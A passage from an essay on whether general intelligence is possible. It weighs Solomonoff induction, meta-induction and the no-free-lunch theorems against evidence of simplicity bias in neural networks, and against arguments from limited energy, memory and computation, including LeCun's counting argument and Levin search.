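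Sterkenburg is sceptical about approximation for other reasons. A longer search doesn't guarantee a better estimate of Solomonoff's probabilities, although the estimates eventually converge. Any computable predictor also counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

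In 2016 he thought a different reading was more promising, in which computability limits the methods we can design rather than the world. Solomonoff's predictor would then be the best we can do, because it would eventually predict as well as any method available to us. In his 2026 chapter he concludes that this fails too. The predictions themselves can't be approximated steadily from below, so the predictor isn't one of the methods available to us.

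Of these objections, this one most weakens the case for using Solomonoff induction as evidence that general intelligence is possible. The limit on mistakes applies to a predictor that nobody can build, and it doesn't carry over to an approximation for all computable sequences. The theory still shows that generality is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Whether a machine with limited resources can be general depends on how well particular computable learners do on real-world problems.

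### Local facts or a universal method

The philosopher John Norton rejects universal rules of induction. On his material theory, local facts about the subject justify each induction. Someone who weighs one new one-euro coin can infer that other new ones weigh about the same, because mints make them to a standard. Weighing one potato doesn't justify the same inference about other potatoes. Both inferences go from one case to all cases, so their form can't explain why only the one about coins is good. On this view, a preference for simple rules is justified only where facts about the subject support it.

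This account leads to a regress, because the baker also learned about mints by induction, and that induction needed local facts of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald face the same regress when they say that the choice of a model rests on earlier inferences. If Norton is right, a general agent succeeds because it has learned a great many facts rather than one excellent rule. Such an agent could still have great breadth, but the claim that a single mechanism explains its success would need separate support.

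The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends a universal method, *meta-induction*, which combines the predictions of other methods and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. According to Sterkenburg, it rests on results about combining expert advice. Suppose we start with 1,000 equally weighted methods and score forecasts with the logarithmic penalty. The combined forecast's total penalty then exceeds the best method's by at most 10 bits on every possible sequence, even if most of the methods are useless and the world is lawless.

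The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who accepted in the 1930s that we can't prove induction will succeed. He tried instead to show that it will succeed if any method does. Sterkenburg finds Reichenbach's version unconvincing but considers the modern one more promising.

Wolpert's argument about the two professors also applies here: averaged over all possible universes, backing the past winner does no better than backing the past loser. This is consistent with the 10-bit guarantee, because in most possible sequences no method in the pool predicts well, so staying close to the best of them doesn't help. Where some method works, the combined forecast will do nearly as well, while a forecaster who backs past losers may do very badly.

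Meta-induction thus gives a reason to follow methods that have predicted well without assuming a lawful world. Solomonoff's theory offers no such reason to prefer simplicity. But the quality of meta-induction's forecasts is limited by the methods in its pool, and by Putnam's argument, no computable meta-inductivist can have this guarantee for every computable method. A general agent would have to invent good methods as well as choose between them.

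### Weak hypotheses instead of short ones

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that a learner should choose the weakest valid hypothesis, rather than the shortest, to maximise the chance that it will hold for new cases. He says that weakness has nothing to do with the length of a description.

In logic, one statement is weaker than another if it rules out less. "This loaf will take between 30 and 40 minutes" is weaker than "This loaf will take 35 minutes", although it is longer. The weaker statement is also more likely to be true, since it holds whenever the other does. "This loaf will take some amount of time" is weaker still, but it doesn't tell a baker when the loaf will be done. The criterion must therefore exclude hypotheses too vague to give an answer, so it matters that Bennett compares only valid ones.

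Bennett presents his result as a proof that weakness is necessary and sufficient for the best chance of generalising. But that chance depends on how likely the various tasks are. If every labelling of the unseen cases were equally likely, and the learner had to give one label for each, no preference between hypotheses would help. A preference for weakness therefore needs some assumption about the tasks or the language that describes them, as the Occam prior does. If Bennett is right, Occam's razor is not the best general bias, but a learner that preferred weak hypotheses would still apply a single preference in every domain.

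## Do neural networks have a bias towards simplicity that works across domains?

Neural networks are the main candidates for general learning among the learners that computers can run. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose results depend on many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers for its training examples.

Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and they can memorise even randomly assigned labels. They could therefore fit real training data in a vast number of ways that would fail on new cases. They usually do well on new cases anyway, so they must have some inductive bias towards fits that generalise.

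### What networks with random weights compute

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on a very small problem, Boolean functions of seven inputs. If the inputs describe a loaf, they distinguish 128 kinds, and each function is a rule that sorts all 128 into "done" and "not done". There are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and the study's ten-layer network could represent any of them.

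To find the network's prior, they gave it random weights, noted which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The more often a function came up, the higher its prior probability. They estimated a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings with many repeated parts. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior.

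Earlier studies had found a similar bias but couldn't vary it much, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues were able to weaken the bias by using networks with the tanh activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input). In these networks, the bias gets weaker as the spread of the random starting weights gets wider.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias made clearly fewer errors than networks with the weak one when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Averaged over all possible functions, both kinds of network and the random learner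 would do equally badly, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Why a weaker preference isn't enough

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times the average probability. This wasn't enough, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about 1,000 times as many at 60 bits as at 50. If each function at 60 bits is a thousandth as probable as one at 50, the two groups have about the same total probability. If each is 1/32 as probable, simpler functions are still individually favoured, but the 60-bit group has about 32 times the total probability. At the same rate, a group 100 bits more complex than another has about 10<sup>15</sup> times its total probability.

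The strongly biased network had nearly equal total probability at every level of complexity, so the training data could determine which level it ended up at. The weakly biased network was almost certain to compute a complex function before training, and training didn't overcome this. It typically ended up with a function more complex than the true one, while the strongly biased network typically ended up with a simpler one.

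In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Once the limit was high enough to include the true function, raising it further increased the errors of the learner that picked at random, but hardly affected those of the strongly biased network. A soft preference for simplicity can thus provide much of the benefit of a strict limit, without anyone having to know in advance where to set it.

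A 2023 preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether the prior predicts what training produces. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied the prior probability by an estimate of how likely the best functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions trained networks found. This suggests that much of the bias is present before training, although the preprint doesn't rule out that the training method adds useful biases too.

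The preprint also reports similar patterns for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Networks with the stronger bias did better on both. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which made the true function more complex, shrank this advantage.

These experiments could weaken the networks' bias but not significantly strengthen it, so they don't show that the usual strength is best. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the success of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

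### Tables, strings and formulas

A network that favours simple functions will do well in many domains only if the true functions in those domains are simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that these functions are simple, and that real datasets from very different fields share this kind of structure.

Their first evidence is that networks can compress the labels in real datasets. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of *p*, we can store that label in about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, the same penalty we used to compare the coin predictors. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. A million yes-or-no labels then take about 469,000 bits. If the classifier itself takes 100,000 bits, the total is 569,000 bits instead of a million. A saving that large would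 be practically impossible if the labels came from coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on most of the tables they tried, and on two collections of images.

Goldblum and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on tables of data about subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays. These networks are designed for images, with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Each feature in the tables became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers calculated an upper limit on each network's error from how far they could compress it after training, and the limit was close to the actual error. They conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success on these tables.

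This is evidence that one mechanism works in several domains, but not that a single trained agent has great breadth, because each table had its own network.

Language models have a similar bias even before they learn any language. Goldblum and colleagues replaced the trained weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random ones and used it to generate strings of ten binary symbols. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Simpler strings were exponentially more likely, and the bias was even stronger in the trained version of GPT-2. An untrained model can therefore predict the next symbol of a simple string better than chance.

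They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on sequences of whole numbers. The sequences came from formulas built from the number 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. This preference might come from the vast amount of text GPT-3 was trained on. The experiment with untrained GPT-2 is better evidence that the network's design contributes.

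### One learner for small and large datasets

Practitioners often choose a small, restricted model when they have little data and a large, flexible one when they have a lot. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one flexible model can work in both cases if it has a soft preference for simple solutions.

Their simplest example is fitting a curve. A formula with many high powers of *x* can pass through a few points but swing wildly between them. They kept the high powers but added a penalty for each power that grew with the square of its exponent. The penalised formula did at least as well as one with only low powers when there were few data points, and at least as well as an unpenalised formula with high powers when there were many.

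They then combined two image classifiers. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on small collections such as CIFAR-10, and ViT-B/16 is a larger one that does better on ImageNet, which has over a million images. The combined learner used a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty on the larger network's weight. It did well on both small and large collections, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand. But people designed and combined the networks, and both tasks were image classification, so the experiment supports only a modest kind of generality.

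Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much data it would take to automate a choice among many more models. If we test 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keep the best, there is a more than 99% probability that its error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. But the computing time grows in proportion to the number of models, and they call the procedure impractical.

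### Text models that compress images and speech

The better a model predicts the next piece of a file, the fewer bits we need to store the file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* to test whether language models trained mainly on text can find patterns in other kinds of data. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Google DeepMind introduced in 2022.

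They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The last column adds the size of the compressor itself. Conventional compressors could use the whole file, while the neural networks processed only 2,048 bytes at a time.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Images, counting the compressor |
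|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, for any file | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 100.0% | 57.9% |
| PNG, for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% | 58.5% |
| FLAC, for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% | 61.9% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% | 216.5% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% | 14,048.0% |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it had been trained on text. The paper's abstract gives even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns in its input without any change to its weights. They think it possible but unlikely that the training text included some encoded images or recordings.

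The small network, with 3.2 million weights, also learned from text, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. It has the same general type of design as Chinchilla, so a preference for simplicity built into the design can't by itself explain Chinchilla's success. The difference must come from the scale of the model, the variety of its training text, or both.

The last column reverses the ranking. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with a one-gigabyte file would mean sending about 140 times the original amount of data. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models like this would need to compress terabytes of data or more before the savings made up for their size. They also mention counting the program that trains the network instead of the trained weights, but the receiver would then have to repeat the training while unpacking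 the file, which would take a great deal of computation for such large models.

We should count the weights if we want to know how much a learner can do with little built in. But if we want to know how well a trained model handles new kinds of data, the weights are part of what it already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues build a theory of induction around this second view. They favour programs that are short given all the information the learner already has, rather than programs that are short in an absolute sense. For example, to a reader who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "text of Hamlet" completely describe the play. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains further information about the data. They also think there is evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

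A follow-up study, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text, images, audio and combinations of these. They compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Training on several kinds of data made the networks only slightly worse at compressing each one. But they failed to beat standard compressors on kinds of data they had not been trained on. For networks of this size, the range of data they could compress well depended mostly on the variety of their training data.

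### Training on the output of random programs

If varied training data matters so much, one could train a network on the output of every kind of program. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Solomonoff's prior is defined by running programs chosen by coin flips, and this is a finite version of that process. In theory, a network with enough capacity and perfect training would learn to predict as that prior does, within the limits on program length and running time.

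All the networks had a lower loss than an upper limit that the researchers had calculated for Solomonoff's predictor. This is impressive in one way, because they calculated the limit using the programs that generated the sequences, and the networks never saw those programs. But the limit is loose, so a network could beat it and still predict much worse than Solomonoff's predictor.

They also trained networks on simpler random sources, for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor, and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory) came close.

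Finally, they tested whether training on random programs helped the networks with other problems. On fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers' accuracy rose only slightly. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols also failed on sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction. They add that ordinary language models have an advantage because their training text, written by people, suits the tasks people care about, whereas a random program will almost never produce something like a drawing of a cow.

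### Good on average, bad on rare tasks

A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor for its mixture of training tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this matters. Let η be the network's excess penalty, in bits, over a whole sequence, averaged over the mixture. If we also average the prediction error over the mixture, the approximation adds only an amount proportional to η. But in a single environment μ with weight *w*<sub>μ</sub>, it can add an amount proportional to

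η / *w*<sub>μ</sub>

With Solomonoff's weights, the extra error can grow as η · 2<sup>K</sup>, where K is the environment's complexity, while the limit on the ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to K.

The average penalty can stay low even when the worst case is bad. Suppose one training sequence in a million has a particular opening, and the network guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after it. Each guess adds at most one bit to the penalty, so the average penalty per sequence rises by at most 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. That increase would be hard to notice, but a user whose task begins with that opening would get 10,000 random guesses in a row.

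Li and Teng think this contrast helps explain why models do well on benchmarks but badly in some rare situations. The theorem shows only that a low average penalty doesn't rule out such failures. They also prove that the damage is limited if no task is much more common in use than it was in training, which is a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks to the training data.

No computable predictor can have a finite η for Solomonoff's full mixture and endless sequences. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence by Li and Teng's theorem, but Putnam's argument constructs a computable sequence on which it fails at every step. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Sterkenburg's work, that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Guarantees of this kind for networks that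 we can build have to be limited to finite sequences or a smaller collection of environments.

### When simpler is worse

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, dispute that a preference for simplicity is always best. They build on earlier findings that this preference comes from a common activation function, the ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used a training procedure to find an activation function for each task. For images, the best functions it found were nearly identical to the ReLU and a close relative. For several other tasks, it found functions that favoured more complex solutions and worked better than the ReLU.

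This counts against any claim that neural networks have the one right bias for real-world data. But it is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues, because the claim that general learning is possible only requires a single bias that beats chance in many domains, even if it isn't the best bias in each one.

A simple solution can also fit the training data for the wrong reason. If all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network could learn that a green background means "cow". *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so we should be suspicious when a very simple model seems to solve one. Among other things, it proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts.

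None of these studies could measure Kolmogorov complexity itself, so each used a substitute. Mingard and colleagues used a compression measure for Boolean functions and, for images, a measure based on how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. Goldblum and colleagues counted the terms in formulas that can't contain loops. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists further measures and proposes one based on frequency, roughly how quickly a network's output changes with its input.

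These measures can disagree. The rule "the loaf is done if an odd number of its seven features are present" has a very short program, but changing any single feature reverses the answer, so a frequency-based measure would rate it as highly complex. Networks show a preference for simplicity on several measures, which is evidence of a real tendency but doesn't establish that they follow Solomonoff's prior in particular.

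Kolmogorov complexity may also be the wrong standard for a learner with limited computing power. A short program can generate a long stream of digits that, if its method is secure, no practical learner can tell from coin flips. The stream is simple by Kolmogorov's definition, but the learner can't find usable patterns in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, that counts only the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and separates it from what that observer can't predict. The paper suggests training models on data with high epiplexity because they could reuse the structure on unfamiliar tasks, but epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

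## Do limited time, memory and energy rule out general intelligence?

Any agent we could build has limited memory, energy and time. The appeal to Turing machines and Solomonoff induction both leave out these limits, so neither can show that general intelligence is possible in practice. Some sceptics go further and argue that the limits make it impossible. Their arguments concern the energy needed to learn many tasks, the storage needed to hold many functions, the computing time needed to find the right one, and what an agent gives up to stay flexible.

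### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues compare two systems with the same finite amount of energy. One uses it on a finite set of tasks, while the other spreads it over infinitely many. As the number of tasks grows, the energy for each approaches zero, so the system with fewer tasks should do better. They present this as another way to state the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem ignores the resources that computing uses. It would hold even for agents with unlimited energy, so the argument about energy needs its own premises.

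Different tasks can draw on the same skills, so they don't each need a separate share of time, memory and energy, contrary to one premise of the argument. Suppose the baker has 1,000 hours for study, and each new job in the bakery requires 100 hours of learning reading and arithmetic plus 5 hours of learning the job itself. Starting from nothing each time, the baker could learn nine jobs, but learning reading and arithmetic only once would leave 900 hours, enough for 180 jobs. Some skills even cover an unlimited number of problems. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two numbers that fit on the page without having studied each pair separately.

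The argument also wrongly assumes that the agent must prepare for every task beforehand. The baker can wait until the oven breaks before learning to repair it. If 500 unfamiliar problems turn up in a lifetime, the baker needs only enough energy to deal with those 500 and to maintain a brain that can learn.

Without these two premises, the argument still rules out an agent that is ready from the start for infinitely many unrelated tasks. Being ready for all of them is close to succeeding on every possible problem, and almost nobody claims that an agent can do that.

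Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure, but they warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a network's capacity or pull its weights in conflicting directions, so that learning one makes it worse at another. They also point to large models that send each query to a specialised subset of their weights, which they see as an acknowledgement that uniform generality doesn't work. A model of this kind still answers all the queries, though, so its design is evidence against a single uniform mechanism but not against the model's breadth.

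Their leading example of specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They expect that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry won't match a specialist at proteins, unless it contains specialised parts. This may be good advice about what to build, but it only concerns which system will be best at one task. An agent can do well at a great many tasks without being the best at any of them.

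### Are the limits of brains limits on intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on ecology. An organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They think competition likewise pushes companies to specialize and will do the same to AI systems, because people will neglect systems that are too costly or unreliable for the work at hand.

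Kevin Kelly, writing in Wired, compared a broad intelligence to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to a similar argument by Erik Hoel. It accepts that no mind can be the best at everything, but attributes many limits on human thinking to the human body. A larger brain would use more energy, produce more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Smaller neurons could be packed more densely, but ours are already near the size at which random misfiring becomes a serious problem.

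The essay adds that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, often by getting along with other people, and that this only partly overlaps with selecting for skill at solving problems. A machine doesn't need to digest food, fight infections or be likeable in a small group, so it could lack many human abilities and still have everything it needs for science or engineering.

This weakens the inference from animals to machines, but it doesn't establish how far machines can go, since they also use energy and produce heat. The essay acknowledges that machines will have limits. It predicts that those limits will be far beyond ours, but most of its evidence is about why ours are low.

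### An alternative goal for AI

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI, instead of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills.

They say this goal avoids the problem of feasibility because it concerns the ability to learn tasks, not to do them all at once. That is a good answer to the argument about energy, but anyone else could give it too. Hassabis, for example, could use it to defend a system that can learn anything computable. By the definition used in most of this debate, an SAI would also be generally intelligent, with a wider range than any human.

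Speed alone isn't an adequate measure, because a system that learned only three tasks, in a minute each, would beat one that learned 3,000 tasks in a day each. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the range of learnable tasks in their introduction but omit it from their formal metric. They also don't define "useful", a word they included to rule out a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. Defenders of general intelligence exclude such tasks for the same reason.

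To reach SAI, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without labels from people. They want the system to acquire "generic knowledge" that helps with many later tasks. They also favour world models, which let a system simulate the effects of its actions before it takes them. Both methods depend on tasks having something in common. If every task needed a separate share of energy, there would be no generic knowledge to acquire.

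They don't expect one architecture to be enough, and they describe the brain as "a system of systems". Their positive proposal is therefore compatible with broad intelligence, and conflicts mainly with the idea that one uniform mechanism will produce it.

### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun gives another argument, which he calls "quasi-mathematical", in a 2019 interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either on or off. Recognising a pattern, such as a cat, then means computing a function that answers yes or no for each possible combination of a million bits. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

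In the interview, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, but this is the number of possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> functions, which makes his point much stronger. With three fibres, for instance, there are eight inputs and 256 functions, just as there were 256 ways to label the eight bowls of oatmeal.

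In his follow-up to Hassabis, LeCun compared the number of functions with the number a brain can store. To repeat the calculation, we can suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections, each described by 32 bits. The table compares this brain with an imaginary computer that stores one bit in every atom of the observable universe. The last row is for questions that someone could write in 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character.

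| What we are counting | Bits needed to specify one | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no functions of a million bits | About 10<sup>301,030</sup> | 2 to the power of 10<sup>301,030</sup> |
| Functions a computer of 10<sup>80</sup> atoms can store | 10<sup>80</sup> | 2 to the power of 10<sup>80</sup> |
| Functions a brain can store | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
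| Yes-or-no questions of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 2 to the power of 8,000 |

LeCun is right that the brain can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of a computer made from the whole universe. By this standard, every finite object is ridiculously specialised, so we can't use the standard to judge whether people are narrower than some other agent we could build or meet.

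Nearly all the functions in the top row are also incompressible. Writing one of them down would take about 10<sup>301,030</sup> bits, so nobody could set it as a task or check the answers. Nobody could learn it from examples either. A person who saw ten images a second for eighty years, without sleeping, would see about 25 billion. For a typical function, these would give no information about any other image.

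In the bottom row, by contrast, the brain has far more possible settings than there are questions a person could ask in 1,000 characters, so lack of storage isn't the obstacle for tasks of this kind. A brain may still be unable to learn to answer all of these questions, since one might ask whether an image contains the solution to a code that nobody can break.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments from huge numbers of possibilities to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists estimate that only a minute fraction of possible proteins would work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. This wrongly assumes that evolution picks proteins at random. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and the proteins behind our perception of red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. A search can succeed even when most possibilities fail, if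 working solutions are close enough together for it to move from one to the next.

LeCun doesn't make exactly this mistake, since he compares two numbers without inferring that brains can't learn to see. His count is a good argument against success on every possible problem. But it gives little evidence of how narrow people are in the world they live in, whose problems are nothing like a random draw from the top row of the table.

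### The scrambled eye and the heat in a gas

Before the count, LeCun gives a more informative example about real brains, in which a device cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order that never changes. No information is lost, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to others nearby. LeCun says a person with such a device would never learn to see as well as other people, even if they had had it since infancy.

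If he is right, the visual cortex has a strong inductive bias that evidence can't fully overturn. But a learner that could compare any two fibres could work out roughly which belong together, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so their fibres would tend to be on at the same time. Specifying one of the possible orders takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, which is a small amount of information for a brain or a laptop.

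Engineers could make the repair for the patient by recording the signals, running the comparison and sending them back in the right order. They would have shown some generality by using computers to solve the problem, though the visual cortex would be as specialised as before. Its bias also rarely does any harm, because neighbouring points are similar in nearly every scene that people see.

LeCun claims that we don't notice the problems beyond us, and his more interesting example is the air in a container. A single short equation relates its pressure, volume, temperature and quantity. But a litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, each with its own position and momentum. Physicists call what we don't know about them entropy. LeCun says the molecules' motion may have a strong structure that we are not wired to perceive.

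This example complicates any estimate of how broad human intelligence is, because we list the problems that our world poses and may leave out the ones we can't see. But people have reduced some of these blind spots, often by using instruments and mathematics to find structure that their senses don't detect. They discovered X-rays and worked out that heat is the motion of molecules, even though nothing in the visual cortex is wired for either.

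### Universal methods that take too long

Finding the right function may be an obstacle even if storing it isn't. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but a computer could in principle run versions of it with a time limit.

One of these, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, works on problems whose solutions we can check. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of *L* bits gets a share of about 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. If that program would solve the problem in time *T* on its own, the search will find a solution in time

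2<sup>*L*</sup> × *T*

or a little more. Here *T* includes the time it takes to check the solution.

The factor 2<sup>*L*</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can plan delivery routes, and doubling the number of addresses doubles the time it takes. Then Levin's search also takes twice as long when the addresses double. In this sense, it is as fast as the best program for any such problem, up to a constant factor. But in this example the constant is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Even for a 100-bit program that runs in a millionth of a second, the search could take 40 million billion years.

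Hutter designed AIXI*tl*, a similar version of his ideal agent, AIXI. Before each action, AIXI*tl* runs every program of at most *l* bits for at most *t* steps. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any other agent within these limits, provided there is a short enough proof that the other agent never overestimates its expected reward. The computing time for each action is roughly proportional to *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, so allowing programs to be one bit longer roughly doubles it.

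These methods are general, but they need so much computation that they are useless for anything but the simplest problems. This is a strong objection to building a general intelligence by searching through all programs from scratch. But an agent with experience doesn't have to start from scratch. Suppose the baker has already learned how to read a map, estimate distances and compare two routes. A program for planning deliveries might take 100 bits to write from scratch, but only 20 bits if it can use these skills. If the program runs in a millionth of a second, Levin's search would need about a second to find it.

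Knowledge therefore saves an enormous amount of time, but only where it is relevant. The same skills would shorten a program for diagnosing a sick horse by much less. So the sceptic is right that an efficient learner needs biases suited to its world. How many tasks one stock of knowledge can help with depends on how much the tasks have in common.

### Planning in the worst case

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that much of what people mean by being able to "do anything" is planning, and that planning is intractable in the worst case. They mention STRIPS, a standard way to describe a planning problem as a list of true-or-false facts and the actions that change them. With 100 such facts, there are up to about 10<sup>30</sup> possible situations. For some problems, even the shortest plan is extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another,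 one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes more than 18 billion billion moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

A specialist could do no better on this puzzle, because no shorter plan exists. On other problems, a specialist has an advantage because it can ignore most possible environments and goals and use the structure of the few it expects. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that there is no reason for planning across arbitrary environments to be efficient, though they accept that planning often works in practice.

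The conclusion is right about arbitrary environments, but a worst-case result is about one method that has to solve every problem of a given form. The baker can plan the work for a wedding without a method that also solves the hardest puzzles anyone could devise. A broad agent can learn several special methods and recognise when each applies. It will still fail on problems where none of them works, as specialists do outside their own field.

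Limited time and memory affect how well people play chess, but limited memory hasn't stopped them from learning it, along with thousands of other games. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are some 1.8 billion ways to play the next three moves on each side. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that people are bad at chess because they are slow to explore these possibilities and don't have enough memory. Hassabis accepted that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has finite memory and limited time to decide. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

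### Simple rules that no efficient learner can find

Cryptography provides a more exact limit. Modern encryption uses a secret key, often 128 bits long, to turn each message into something that looks random. Suppose a flour supplier encrypts the date each day and uses the first bit of the result to decide whether to offer a discount. The supplier can compute the answer instantly, but to the baker, who doesn't have the key, the discounts look like coin tosses.

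The rule is simple by Kolmogorov's measure. If the encryption program and the key together take 5,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 5,000 mistakes in total. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner could do noticeably better than chance, even if it could ask about any dates it liked. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all.

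Nobody has proved that any encryption is secure in this sense, but banks and governments rely on the assumption that some is, and most computer scientists believe it. If they are right, no efficient agent can learn every simple rule, so a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee success even in a world where everything has a short description. The AI Podcast Clips example of structure hidden in the motion of a gas might be a natural case of a simple rule that efficient agents can't learn.

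Specialising wouldn't help, however, because a learner devoted to this one supplier would also fail unless someone had given it the key. So these rules limit all efficient learning, narrow or broad, and don't make broad learning harder than narrow learning. How much they matter to general intelligence depends on how often they occur outside cryptography. People have to design codes carefully to make them hard to break, which suggests that most regularities in nature are easier to find, but nobody has counted how many are.

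### A proof that learning can't produce human-like AI?

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from the theory of computation. As Gyges reports, they claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

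In their setting, a learner receives examples of situations and the suitable behaviour in each, and must produce a program that behaves suitably in new situations. The program only has to do better than chance by more than a negligible amount. Gyges reports their estimate that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations, roughly as many as one yes-or-no choice per second would produce.

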